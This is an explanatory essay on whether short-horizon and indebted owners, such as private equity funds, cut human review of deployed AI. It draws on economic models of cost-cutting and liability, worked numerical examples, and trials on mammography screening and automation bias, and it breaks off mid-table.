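# Investor Time Horizons, Ownership and Human Review of Deployed AI

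## Who owns the companies that use AI, and what human review consists of

Companies increasingly use AI to make decisions that employees used to make. Health insurers use it to assess claims, landlords to set rents, social media companies to remove posts, and some taxi services to drive their cars. These systems make mistakes, so many companies pay people to check their output. Checking adds wage costs and slows the work. Managers decide how much checking to keep, and they answer to owners, who differ in how they make their money and how soon they need it.

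One worry is that owners who need quick returns will push managers to remove human review, since the saving appears in the accounts at once while the harm may appear years later or fall on someone else. This applies most obviously to private equity (PE) funds, which buy whole companies, change how they run and usually sell them within several years, but also to venture investors and stock-market investors who watch quarterly earnings. No known study measures the effect directly, but research in economics, psychology, medicine and corporate governance provides evidence on parts of it. Combining this evidence requires some knowledge of what human review is and how different owners earn their return.

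### Deployers and the forms of review

The company at issue is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own operations, rather than the developer that built it. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act makes much the same distinction. A deployer uses a system "under its authority", while a "provider" develops one, or has it developed, and brings it to market or puts it into service. An insurer that licenses a claims model from a software vendor is a deployer. A company that builds driverless cars and runs them as taxis is both developer and deployer. Reviewers usually work for the deployer or for a contractor it pays, so their wages reduce the profits of the deployer's owners.

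Human review means that a person checks an automated output before or soon after it takes effect and has the power to change or stop it. Researchers and lawmakers more often use the broader term "human oversight". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes in it correcting single outputs in real time, retraining a model whose performance has drifted, and the work of compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts.

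Suppose an insurer uses a model for prior authorization, the approval it requires before it will pay for a treatment. It has several ways to involve people:

- A physician decides each request, with the model's recommendation on the screen as advice.
- The model drafts the decision and a physician approves each one before it goes out.
- Decisions go out automatically while an employee watches the queue and can pull one back.
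- An employee audits a sample of past decisions, say one in ten.
- Nobody checks, and errors come to light only if patients appeal.

Each step down the list generally takes fewer paid hours per decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms for these arrangements: the human is "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting objectives and looking at aggregate results.

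Writers use these phrases loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a test that is easier to apply, which is whether the decision would still take effect if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is a "gate", and if it would, the person is a "switch", who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. Older scales of automation do not mark this distinction. The best known is a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and many later scales are based on it (*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, 2026). In the version that Baum and Laux discuss, the computer at level five acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human limited time to veto. The single step from level five to level six therefore changes the person from a gate to a switch.

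An insurer looking for savings can dismiss the people who watch the queue with less immediate disruption than the physicians who must sign every decision. If it dismisses some of these physicians, requests pile up the next morning, and the company has to redesign the process or rush those who remain. Dismissing the people who watch the queue does not interrupt the work, but the queue then goes unmonitored.

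Sample audits are weaker still. In Baum and Laux's terms, an audit after the fact can change how the system treats later cases but cannot rescue the decision being audited. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly says in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that occasional spot checks do not amount to meaningful human involvement, because some decisions are never checked. An audit still counts as human review here if it comes soon enough to reverse a wrong denial, but not if it only feeds a yearly report.

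AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little instruction, do not fit the scheme well. An agent may take hundreds of actions in an hour and ask its user to approve some of them, which formally makes the user a gate. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes an "approval fatigue" in which users keep clicking through such requests and stop paying attention to what they approve.

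### Real and nominal review

Nominal review is review by people who lack the time, information or authority to change the outcome. A physician's signature on every denial, for example, does not show that the physician could have reached a different answer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people formally make while in effect passing on the machine's suggestion.

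Time is the easiest condition to measure. A physician with 48 requests in an eight-hour shift has ten minutes for each. At 480 requests, that falls to one minute, but the company can still truthfully tell a regulator that a physician reviews every case.

It is harder to judge from outside whether reviewers have enough information. A reviewer who sees only a recommendation and a score has little basis for questioning them, whereas one who also sees the patient's record and the reasons for the recommendation can form a separate opinion. The order in which reviewers see this information may also matter because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, stress that this bias is hard to combat because its technical, psychological and social causes interact. *Data Governance for Generative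 and Agentic AI* includes among its remedies requiring reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

Human review also depends on whether reviewers have the authority to overrule a system and what happens to them when they do. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to overrule the system, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes for fear of scrutiny from above. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax and welfare records from 2016 to 2019 to claim back supposed overpayments. Employees were responsible for validating the debt notices, but performance targets favoured the number of notices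 over their accuracy. Public bodies without shareholders ran both schemes, so nominal review can arise without investor pressure for profit.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have the means to intervene, know enough to see when intervention is needed, be in control of their own conduct (not exhausted, for example) and want to do the job properly. Motivation depends partly on the employer. A reviewer who earns a bonus for speed has a reason to agree with the AI, because agreeing is quicker than disagreeing, which usually requires an explanation.

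Some of these conditions leave evidence that an outsider could inspect. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers whether reviewers have a maximum workload per shift, whether their job description says they may overrule the system, and whether they can halt it without reprisal. It also suggests recording how often they overrule it. On its own, a rate near zero could mean either an excellent system or an inattentive reviewer. The checklist also includes planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, which helps to tell the two apart.

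A company can therefore cut review in two ways. It can switch to a less thorough form of review, such as auditing some decisions instead of approving each one, which changes a written procedure and leaves a record. It can also keep the procedure and raise reviewers' quotas. Studies that count only job titles or written policies will miss the higher quotas.

### How owners earn their return

| Owner | Source of the return | Usual period | Who sets the budget |
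|---|---|---|---|
| PE fund | Sale of the whole company at a profit, sometimes dividends before that | Now about six or seven years | Managers, under a board that the fund controls |
| Venture capital (VC) fund | Sale or stock market listing of a few very successful young companies among many failures | Often five to ten years | Founders, with investors on the board; the next round of funding limits spending |
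| Shareholders of a listed company | Rising share price and dividends | Anything from seconds to decades | Chief executive and board, who report results to the market every quarter or half-year |
| Family | Dividends and lasting control | Often decades | Family members or managers they choose |
| Foundation | Dividends, which it spends on its stated purpose | No planned end | Managers, under a board that the foundation elects |
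| Nonprofit organisation | None: surpluses stay in the organisation | No planned end | Managers, under a board of trustees |

The finances of PE bear directly on small recurring costs such as reviewers' wages. Pension funds and other investors commit money to a fund, whose managers charge a yearly fee and customarily keep about a fifth of the profits. The fee for buyout funds averaged 1.6% in 2025, according to the *Global Private Equity Report 2026* (2026) by Bain & Company, a consultancy that advises the industry. Most purchases are leveraged buyouts (LBOs), which *Leveraged Buyouts and Private Equity* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2009) defines as acquisitions by a specialised investment firm using relatively little equity and a relatively large amount of outside debt. The acquired company has to repay that debt from its own earnings. According to Bain, debt typically covered about half of the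 purchase price in 2015 and now covers 30% to 40%.

Buyers and sellers commonly price companies as a multiple of EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). The exit multiple is the sale price divided by yearly EBITDA. In Bain's illustration of a current American deal, a fund buys a company at 14 times EBITDA with 36% debt, sells it after five years at 15 times, and aims to get back 2.5 times the money it put in.

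For example, a fund might pay $700 million for a company with EBITDA of $50 million a year, using $252 million from lenders and $448 million of its own. To reach its target, the fund must have $1.12 billion left after paying off the lenders. If EBITDA grows by 5% a year, the company sells for about $957 million, which leaves the fund about $705 million, or 1.6 times its stake. If EBITDA grows by 12% a year, the company sells for about $1.32 billion, and the fund reaches its target if the company has also repaid around $50 million of the debt. Bain's comparison likewise shows that 5% growth was enough for a typical deal ten years ago, while 10% to 12% is necessary today.

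If the managers cut $1 million a year from the review budget shortly before the sale, and the buyer believes the saving will last, the cut adds $15 million to the price at 15 times EBITDA. A family that never sells saves the same $1 million each year, but still owns the company if the cut causes problems later.

The holding period, the time between an investor's purchase and sale of a company, has been getting longer. Bain reports an average of around seven years at exit, up from five to six between 2010 and 2021. Private Equity Info's *Private Equity Holding Periods Keep Rising in Every Sector* (2026) reports a median of 6.0 years for 2026 so far, about a year more than in 2021. A median gives less weight to the few companies that funds hold for very long. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Private equity buyouts record longer holding periods in 2025* (2025) attributes the increase to valuations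 that have not risen as funds expected and to more expensive borrowing. For a decision about reviewers, the relevant figure is the time left until the sale. Although seven years is long by the standards of the stock market, where many investors keep a share for months, a fund in its sixth year of ownership may have only one year to go.

### Short horizons, high debt and the profit motive

Critics of private equity tend to conflate three features that can occur separately. A short horizon means results after a certain date matter little to the owner. High debt means the company must pay interest even in a bad year, and lenders may take control if it fails to pay, so even a very patient owner may have to cut costs. A strong profit motive means the owner gains from each extra dollar of profit and makes managers pursue it.

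The pursuit of profit, heavy debt and a plan to sell the company do not always occur together. A nonprofit hospital that has borrowed heavily to build a new wing has debt but no owner seeking profit. A family retailer may seek as much profit as possible with no debt and no plan to sell. Venture investors hope for enormous profits while their companies run losses for years, usually with little borrowing. A buyout tends to combine all three features with closer supervision. Kaplan and Strömberg describe buyouts as combining performance-based pay for managers, high debt and active governance. Researchers therefore have difficulty explaining staff cuts after a buyout, since the cuts would be consistent with any of these causes. Policies that target only one feature leave the others in place, so a limit on debt would do nothing about impatient shareholders. A strong profit motive can also be a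 reason to keep reviewers when the company itself pays for the mistakes they prevent.

### Testing the claim one link at a time

The claim that short-term owners make AI less safe by removing human review depends on three assumptions: that a change of ownership leads to cost-cutting, that the cuts reduce the number of people who review AI outputs, and that having fewer reviewers makes outcomes worse. Any one of these can be false. A new owner may raise revenue instead of cutting costs, or may save on rent and purchasing and keep the reviewers. Removing review may also change little, because the software is accurate enough or the review was already nominal. If each assumption had a 70% chance of holding at a given company, and the chances were independent, all three would hold at about 34% of companies.

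Ownership could also affect review because a new owner may be the one who introduces the AI. The 2026 joint ventures between AI laboratories and PE firms make this possibility more pressing. In such cases there is no earlier level of AI review to compare with, so the sensible comparison is with the employees who previously made the decisions.

Researchers who study changes of ownership cannot assign owners to companies at random, and funds choose which companies to buy. A company that cuts staff after a buyout might have done so anyway. Researchers commonly deal with this in two ways.

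Difference-in-differences compares the change at acquired organisations with the change at similar ones that were not acquired. If the number of reviewers per thousand claims falls by 30% at insurers that a fund bought and by 10% at comparable insurers that kept their owners, the estimated effect of the purchase is a 20-percentage-point reduction. The estimate is sound only if the number would have changed by the same percentage in both groups without the purchase.

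An instrumental variable influences who ends up with which kind of owner and affects the outcome only through that influence. In a study of nursing homes, it might be how much closer a patient lives to a home owned by private equity than to any other home, since distance influences which home the patient enters but should not by itself make the patient sicker. The method fails if distance is linked to patients' health in another way, for example because funds buy mostly in cities with better hospitals.

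## What economic theory predicts about owners and review

A plan to sell soon does not by itself give an owner a reason to remove useful review. If buyers know that a company will face heavy losses in two years, they pay less for it today, so the seller bears those losses. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* makes the same point about long-term investment by listed companies: even traders who hold a share very briefly gain from the investment, because they can sell at a higher price before it pays off. When buyers are this well informed, a fund that plans to sell in a year would treat review the same way a family owner would.

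Economists have therefore looked for conditions under which this reasoning fails. Four models from the 1980s and 1990s are relevant to human review, though none concerns AI. They deal with customers who cannot specify quality in a contract, investors who cannot see how a company produced its earnings, managers who waste shareholders' money, and companies too poor to pay for the harm they cause.

### Quality that a contract cannot specify

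Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should pay a private contractor. The manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *c(e)* but lowers the service's value to the public by *b(e)*, and effort *i* into improving quality, which adds *β(i)* after costs. Both sides can observe these changes, but neither can prove them in court, so the contract cannot reward or forbid them.

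With effort measured in money, the best point for society to stop cutting costs is when the last dollar of effort saves one dollar more than the damage it does, or *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*. A contractor who owns the facility can cut costs without permission, keeps all the savings and does not pay for the damage, so the contractor cuts too much, stopping only when the last dollar of effort saves one dollar, or *c′(e) = 1*. A public manager needs the government's approval and receives at most half of the net gain, so the manager cuts too little.

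An insurer that handles claims for an employer's health plan is in much the same position as the contractor. The contract can require a physician to sign every denial, but it can hardly specify how carefully the physician reads the file. Suppose that raising the quota from 50 to 100 cases a day saves $400,000 a year and causes $100,000 of harm through wrong denials, while going from 100 to 200 saves another $200,000 and causes another $150,000 of harm. Each change takes the manager $100,000 worth of effort. Only the move to 100 is worthwhile once harm and effort are both counted, but the insurer gains from both changes and goes to 200. A public manager who received half of the savings minus the harm would stop at 100. If the government could easily replace this manager and still use the manager's idea, the manager's share might fall below $100,000, and the quota would then stay at 50.

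Hart and colleagues conclude that private ownership always lowers costs but may raise or lower quality, since private owners also have a stronger incentive to improve the service. The risk of lower quality disappears if customers can judge quality for themselves and choose among competing suppliers. They consider this a good assumption for most goods but probably the wrong one for health care. A patient who receives a denial cannot easily tell how long anyone spent reviewing the case.

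Time plays no part in this model. A family that plans to own the insurer for a century has the same reason to raise the quota as a fund that will sell next year. The prediction therefore concerns the profit motive and holds for any private owner whose customers cannot check the work. It may also understate the danger, because Hart and colleagues assume that the damage from a cut never exceeds the savings, though they acknowledge that it could with real cuts, such as failing to train prison guards.

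### Earnings that investors cannot take apart

The sale of a company enters the analysis with Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*. Managers in this model can raise this year's earnings by an amount *b* at the expense of next year's, for example by skipping spending that would have paid off later. Each further dollar costs more of next year's earnings than the one before. Investors see only total earnings and use them to forecast the future. The managers will sell a fraction *π* of their shares at today's price, which can also stand for the chance of a takeover or the need to issue new shares. They keep raising current earnings until the cost of one more dollar reaches

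*c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)*

where *r* is the return that shareholders require and *α* is the weight that investors give to the latest earnings when they forecast later ones. With *r* at 10%, managers who never sell (*π* = 0) will give up at most $1.10 next year for an extra dollar today, which is the efficient choice. If they sell a fifth of their shares and *α* is 0.5, they will give up as much as $2.75.

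Investors in the model know that managers inflate earnings, and they discount reported earnings by the right amount. Managers continue anyway because investors cannot tell which companies are honest. A manager who stopped would report lower earnings and still have them discounted. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if managers could commit to honesty.

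This result holds only if outsiders cannot observe the sacrifice. Stein points out that anyone can identify spending on a new factory, whereas extra staff to look after clients may appear in the accounts only as higher operating costs. Reviewers' wages are similar to the wages of those extra staff. The minutes a reviewer spends on each case do not appear in the accounts at all.

The pressure should also vary between companies. Investors can learn little about a start-up's future from its current earnings, so *α* is low. Stein repeats a joke among analysts that they ignore such earnings until they turn positive. But a start-up that must soon raise money from new investors has a high *π*. It may have little reason to inflate its profits but a strong reason to inflate other measures those investors look at, such as user growth.

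### Debt as a cure for waste

Michael Jensen, an economist at Harvard Business School, took a much more favourable view of pressure from investors. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, defines free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders want this money, but managers prefer to spend it, since running a larger company brings them more power and pay. Managers can promise dividends and later cut them, but if they borrow and hand the proceeds to shareholders, they must pay the lenders or risk bankruptcy, and so have less left to waste.

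As Ma and Shleifer (2025) note, Jensen's earlier work with William Meckling focused on managers' perks, while the 1986 paper focused on excessive growth and diversification. Its main example is the oil industry, which kept spending on exploration even though, by one estimate, 30 large companies earned less than 10% a year on it between 1982 and 1984. Jensen saw buyouts as a remedy. In these deals, debt was often ten times equity, top managers frequently held 15–20% of the shares, and the investors who held most of the rest controlled the board. A 1989 article in Harvard Business Review went further, declaring that the listed company had outlived its usefulness in many sectors.

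On this theory, review that costs more than it saves should disappear after a buyout. For example, an insurer may still require a second signature that it introduced when its software made many more mistakes, because no manager has wanted a fight over removing it. Managers who own a fifth of the company and have interest to pay will reconsider that requirement. They should also keep the review that saves more than it costs, because their shares lose value if expensive errors multiply.

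Stein objects that this assumes investors' pressure removes only wasteful spending. A 1988 study by Steven Kaplan found that companies reduced both current costs and investment after buyouts, relative to companies without buyouts. Such cuts could remove only waste, or they could also remove spending that would have paid off later, and the accounts look better in either case.

Jensen expected debt to do the most good in companies with large cash flows and poor growth prospects, and less in fast-growing companies that regularly have to raise money from investors. A mature insurer therefore fits the theory better than a young driverless-taxi company does. In *Active Investors, LBOs, and the Privatization of Bankruptcy*, Jensen (1989) also predicted that troubled buyouts would reorganise cheaply outside the courts, which proved wrong in the early 1990s. A 2018 retrospective, *Eclipse of the Public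 Corporation or Eclipse of the Public Markets?*, found that some of the 1989 article's predictions had come true but other important ones had not.

### Harm larger than the owner's stake

A model of accidents implies another effect of debt. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers people and firms that may owe more than they can pay. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because a court cannot collect more. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, *L* the harm and *y* the injurer's assets. The socially best level of care minimises *x + p(x)L*, but a risk-neutral injurer who is liable for every accident minimises *x + p(x)y*. The smaller *y* is, the less care the injurer takes, and below some level of *y* the injurer takes none.

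Shavell shows that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes injurers pay only if they took too little care. Taking proper care then frees them from liability altogether instead of only making an accident less likely, so it is worthwhile for them even when their assets fall somewhat short of the possible harm.

Insurance restores the incentive to take care if the insurer can observe care and charges more when it is missing. If the insurer cannot observe it, compulsory full cover weakens the incentive further, because the injurer no longer has even its own assets at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches a similar result and adds that such requirements may shut out parties with few assets. An insurer can count human reviewers fairly easily but would find it harder to learn whether they have time to think.

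Shavell does not discuss buyouts, but his argument applies directly to them. The owners of a debt-free company worth $150 million can lose up to $150 million. If a fund buys the company with $50 million of its own money and $100 million of borrowed money, the fund can lose only its $50 million. Lenders and victims bear the rest of any larger loss. Lenders could make review a condition of the loan, but only if they recognise the danger and can check that the company complies.

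### Why AI makes checking relatively expensive

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of verifying the result. More computing power lowers the cost of doing the task. The cost of verification is *wt/S*, where *w* is the verifier's wage, *t* is the time until the output is known to be right or wrong, and *S* is the verifier's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment takes years to show up. In the model, a longer delay raises the cost of verification even if the check itself is quick, because the verifier remains responsible until the outcome is known.

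Experienced people verify faster but earn more. A verifier with twice the experience and three times the wage costs 50% more per check. Experience may also become scarcer, because people gain it by doing the routine work that AI takes over.

Companies automate a task when AI is cheaper than human labour, and verify the output when doing so costs less than a budget *B*, the most they are willing to pay for safety. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". More computing power tends to enlarge this zone because it does not lower the verification cost term *wt/S*. The budget depends on who pays for mistakes. It rises with liability and falls sharply where harm is diffuse and enforcement is weak.

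The paper does not model different kinds of owner, but an owner's horizon would affect the model through *B*. A fund has no reason to spend money preventing losses that come after it sells, unless the buyer deducts them from the price. Long delays would then weaken review both by making it more expensive and by pushing more of the harm past the sale.

These equations are assumptions about how costs behave, not estimates from company data. Some outputs are also easy to check, such as a mathematical proof that may have been hard to find. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) likewise predicts that AI agents will reduce the cost of producing work by more than the cost of defending it. It adds that if work is hard to defend only because too little has been invested in evaluation tools, the difficulty should ease as those tools improve. Catalini and colleagues warn that a second AI system may share the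 blind spots of the system it checks, so companies tempted to use one could see measured costs fall while errors go undetected.

### A worked example

Suppose review at an insurer costs $3 million a year and prevents $4 million a year in losses from lawsuits, which arrive four years after the wrong decisions. Ignoring discounting, a permanent owner gains $1 million a year from review, so the owner keeps the review.

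A fund buys the company, removes review immediately and sells after four years at 12 times EBITDA. By then it has saved $12 million in wages and faced no extra lawsuits. EBITDA is $3 million higher in the year of the sale, which adds $36 million to the price if the buyer does not notice that review was removed, so the fund gains $48 million in total. A buyer that notices plans to restore review, so it pays nothing for the higher EBITDA and deducts the $16 million of losses still to come. The fund then loses $4 million.

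In a further case, based on Stein's model, the buyer cannot tell whether review exists and assumes it does not. The table compares the result, in millions of dollars, with that of a fund that keeps review and sells to a buyer who knows it does.

| What the buyer knows | Fund keeps review | Fund removes review | Gain from removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects nothing | 0 | +48 | +48 |
| Cannot tell, and assumes review has gone | −52 | −4 | +48 |
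| Can tell | 0 | −4 | −4 |

A suspicious buyer deducts $52 million from every offer: $36 million for restoring review and $16 million for the expected lawsuits. Even a fund that kept its reviewers takes this deduction, though it did nothing to warrant it. Buyers therefore protect review by being able to check it, not by being suspicious. A fund with good review would gladly prove it to the buyer, for example by sharing results from tests with planted errors.

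Removal would be unprofitable for the fund only if the buyer had more than about a 92% chance of discovering it. At a 90% chance, the fund would still gain $1.2 million on average.

A fund that holds the company for seven years, about the current average, and sells to an unsuspecting buyer earns the most by keeping review for three years and removing it for the last four. If it removed review a year earlier, $4 million of losses would arrive before the sale. EBITDA would then be $1 million lower than with review, the price would fall by $12 million, and the fund would end up $1 million worse off than if it had kept review throughout.

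Now suppose that a company without review faces a 4% chance each year of a single $100 million loss, payable immediately. The expected loss is still $4 million a year, so review is still worth its $3 million. But if the owners have only $50 million of equity, they cannot lose more than that, and their expected loss is $2 million a year. They save $1 million a year on average by removing review, even if they never intend to sell. They would keep it only if they had more than $75 million at stake. A later buyer might see nothing wrong, since the chance of four years without an accident is about 85%.

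The legal rule can shift this threshold. Suppose review reduces the yearly chance of the accident from 5% to 1% instead of eliminating it. If the company must pay for every accident, review saves the owners 4% of their equity a year, and the threshold remains $75 million. Under a negligence rule that treats review as proper care, a company that keeps review owes nothing after an accident. Review then saves the owners 5% of their equity a year, so they keep review if they have more than $60 million at stake.

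Owners with short horizons may cut useful review when buyers cannot see that it is missing, and indebted owners may cut it when the possible losses exceed their equity. If neither condition holds, an impatient or indebted owner has the same reason to keep it as any other profit-seeking owner.

But some review costs more than it saves. If a better model reduces the losses that reviewers prevent from $4 million to $1 million a year, the company spends $3 million to save $1 million. A family that keeps employing the reviewers out of habit or loyalty loses $2 million a year. A fund that dismisses them raises EBITDA by $2 million and the sale price by $24 million, even if the buyer is fully informed. In both this case and the harmful one, an outsider sees a new owner arrive, reviewers leave and profits rise. To tell them apart, the outsider would need to know how many errors the reviewers would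 have caught.

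## Experiments on what is lost when human review is reduced

In experiments, researchers can measure how many errors reviewers catch, because they plant the errors or wait until the right answers are known. They can also vary who reviews, how long reviewers take and how much they are paid. The largest trials come from medical imaging, where hospitals have reduced human reading of images under controlled conditions.

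### Breast screening with fewer readers

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In 2021 and 2022 the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each scan for cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the riskier ones. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or less, roughly nine in ten, and two read the rest.

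Radiologists did 44% fewer readings when AI supported breast cancer screening than with standard double reading (61,248 against 109,692), according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). They still found more cancers in the AI group, 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) against 262 (5.0 per 1,000) with double reading. The rate of false alarms was almost the same.

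Screening with AI found more cancers, but the extra ones could have been harmless while dangerous ones were missed. The main test was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the underlying counts as 82 and 93. The true ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it could plausibly lie between 0.65 and 1.18, so the trial did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. It did rule out an increase of 20%, the most that the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. Screening caught 80.5% of all the cancers diagnosed in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group.

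MASAI both added software and removed a reader from most scans. AI can raise detection even when the number of readers stays the same. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* includes a Korean programme in which a single radiologist reads each scan, and radiologists there found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without. The second Swedish reader may therefore still have been catching some cancers, but the gain from the software was larger than any loss from removing that reader.

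Two other trials reduced human reading further. In ScreenTrustCAD, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also covers, AI with one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. AI alone found 2% fewer, which counted as no worse under the trial's rules. In a 2026 trial with 31,301 women, described in OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography*, no human read the scans that the software classed as low-risk. The abstract in cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic* reports 64% less work for radiologists and a rise in detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But the programme called back 15% more women for further tests, and the trial did not show that this increase was within its accepted limit.

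These results suggest a hypothesis that studies of ownership could test, that removing a reviewer can be harmless or even beneficial if the deployer measures the effect first. A trial like MASAI can give a fund good evidence that customers will be safe if it halves the number of reviewers, evidence it lacks if it makes the cut only to meet a budget. The effect is easier to measure in cancer screening than in many businesses. Missed tumours are usually found within a few years and Sweden records them in a registry, whereas a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses a treatment may never appeal.

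### Radiologists who see the AI's prediction

A deployer that keeps its reviewers may expect them to combine their own judgement with the AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no added information and others with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

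The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019, so its accuracy is weak evidence about current systems. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the model's and took 4% longer, but on average they became no more accurate. Clinical history, which the model lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

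The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. Radiologists improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a patient did not have a condition, and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. An ideal reasoner would give full weight to both, after allowing for what they have in common. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26, against 0.88 for their own. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image. If a faint shadow slightly raised both the radiologist's and the AI's estimates of the chance of disease, the radiologist would count the same evidence twice.

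Giving too little weight to the machine is the opposite of automation bias, but the result for the deployer can be similar: it pays for a reviewer and gets decisions no better than before. In this experiment, the best policy was usually to let either the AI or an unassisted radiologist decide a case, depending on how confident the AI was. The most accurate division of cases reduced errors and saved $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time, compared with having radiologists read everything unassisted.

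### When reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias does appear in other experiments, though its size varies widely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their answer. They changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and a wrong answer to a correct one in 29. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other.

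Participants in both experiments formed their own opinion before seeing the machine's. Many reviewers at work see the machine's answer from the start. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 online workers also saw the answer from the start, and checked figures on greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the supposed AI suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. After three introductory tables, four of the remaining seven suggestions were wrong.

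The workers caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the mistakes that could be seen only by applying the rules on what counts as a company's emissions. A reviewer of insurance claims may likewise notice a wrong date of birth but miss a misapplied coverage rule.

Half of the workers had to supply the right number whenever they rejected a suggestion. This requirement led them to reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Requiring reviewers to explain each override may have the same effect.

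Bonuses for accuracy made no measurable difference in two experiments. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate tenth, on top of £1.95 for the task. They suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed unattainable, or that people were already doing their best. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance of winning $120 that rose with their accuracy, and this also had no significant effect. Neither experiment paid people for each mistake they caught or penalised them for working slowly, so the results do not show that a bonus for speed would be harmless.

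Evidence on the effect of time pressure is limited. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, people wrongly abandoned answers about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but their resulting estimates were less accurate under pressure. There were only 38 such cases in total, too few for a firm conclusion. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing AI coding agents checked less when time was short, when little was at stake, or when the code was too long or unfamiliar to inspect efficiently. Several checked more carefully after seeing the agent fail.

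This last observation implies a problem with accurate systems, which seldom give reviewers a failure to learn from. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises long-standing research on people who monitor machines, which found that they are more likely to miss a signal as signals become rarer and the watch gets longer, and that they check less as a system becomes more reliable. Most of that research predates current AI. Experiments such as Beck's, in which more than half of the suggestions are wrong, probably overstate how alert reviewers would be to an AI that errs once in a hundred cases.

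A second hypothesis to test is that a reviewer with too little time may protect nobody. Faas and colleagues gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Those who tried to check every answer found this ineffective and frustrating. Lawsuits and press reports describe reviewers at some health insurers who had only seconds or minutes per case.

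### What a review is worth

The value of review depends on how often the AI is wrong (*e*), the share of its errors that the reviewer catches (*c*) and the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes (*f*). With *L* as the cost of an error that gets through, *M* as the cost of a wrong change and *w* as the cost of checking one case, the value per case is

*e × c × L − (1 − e) × f × M − w*

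Suppose an error costs an insurer $500 and wrongly changing a correct decision costs it $200. A careful reviewer takes ten minutes per case, which costs $10 in wages, catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct decisions. A hurried reviewer takes one minute, which costs $1, catches 6% of errors and wrongly changes 0.2% of correct decisions. The table shows the results for 1,000 decisions.

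| Situation | Errors caught | Losses prevented | Cost of wrong changes | Wages | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
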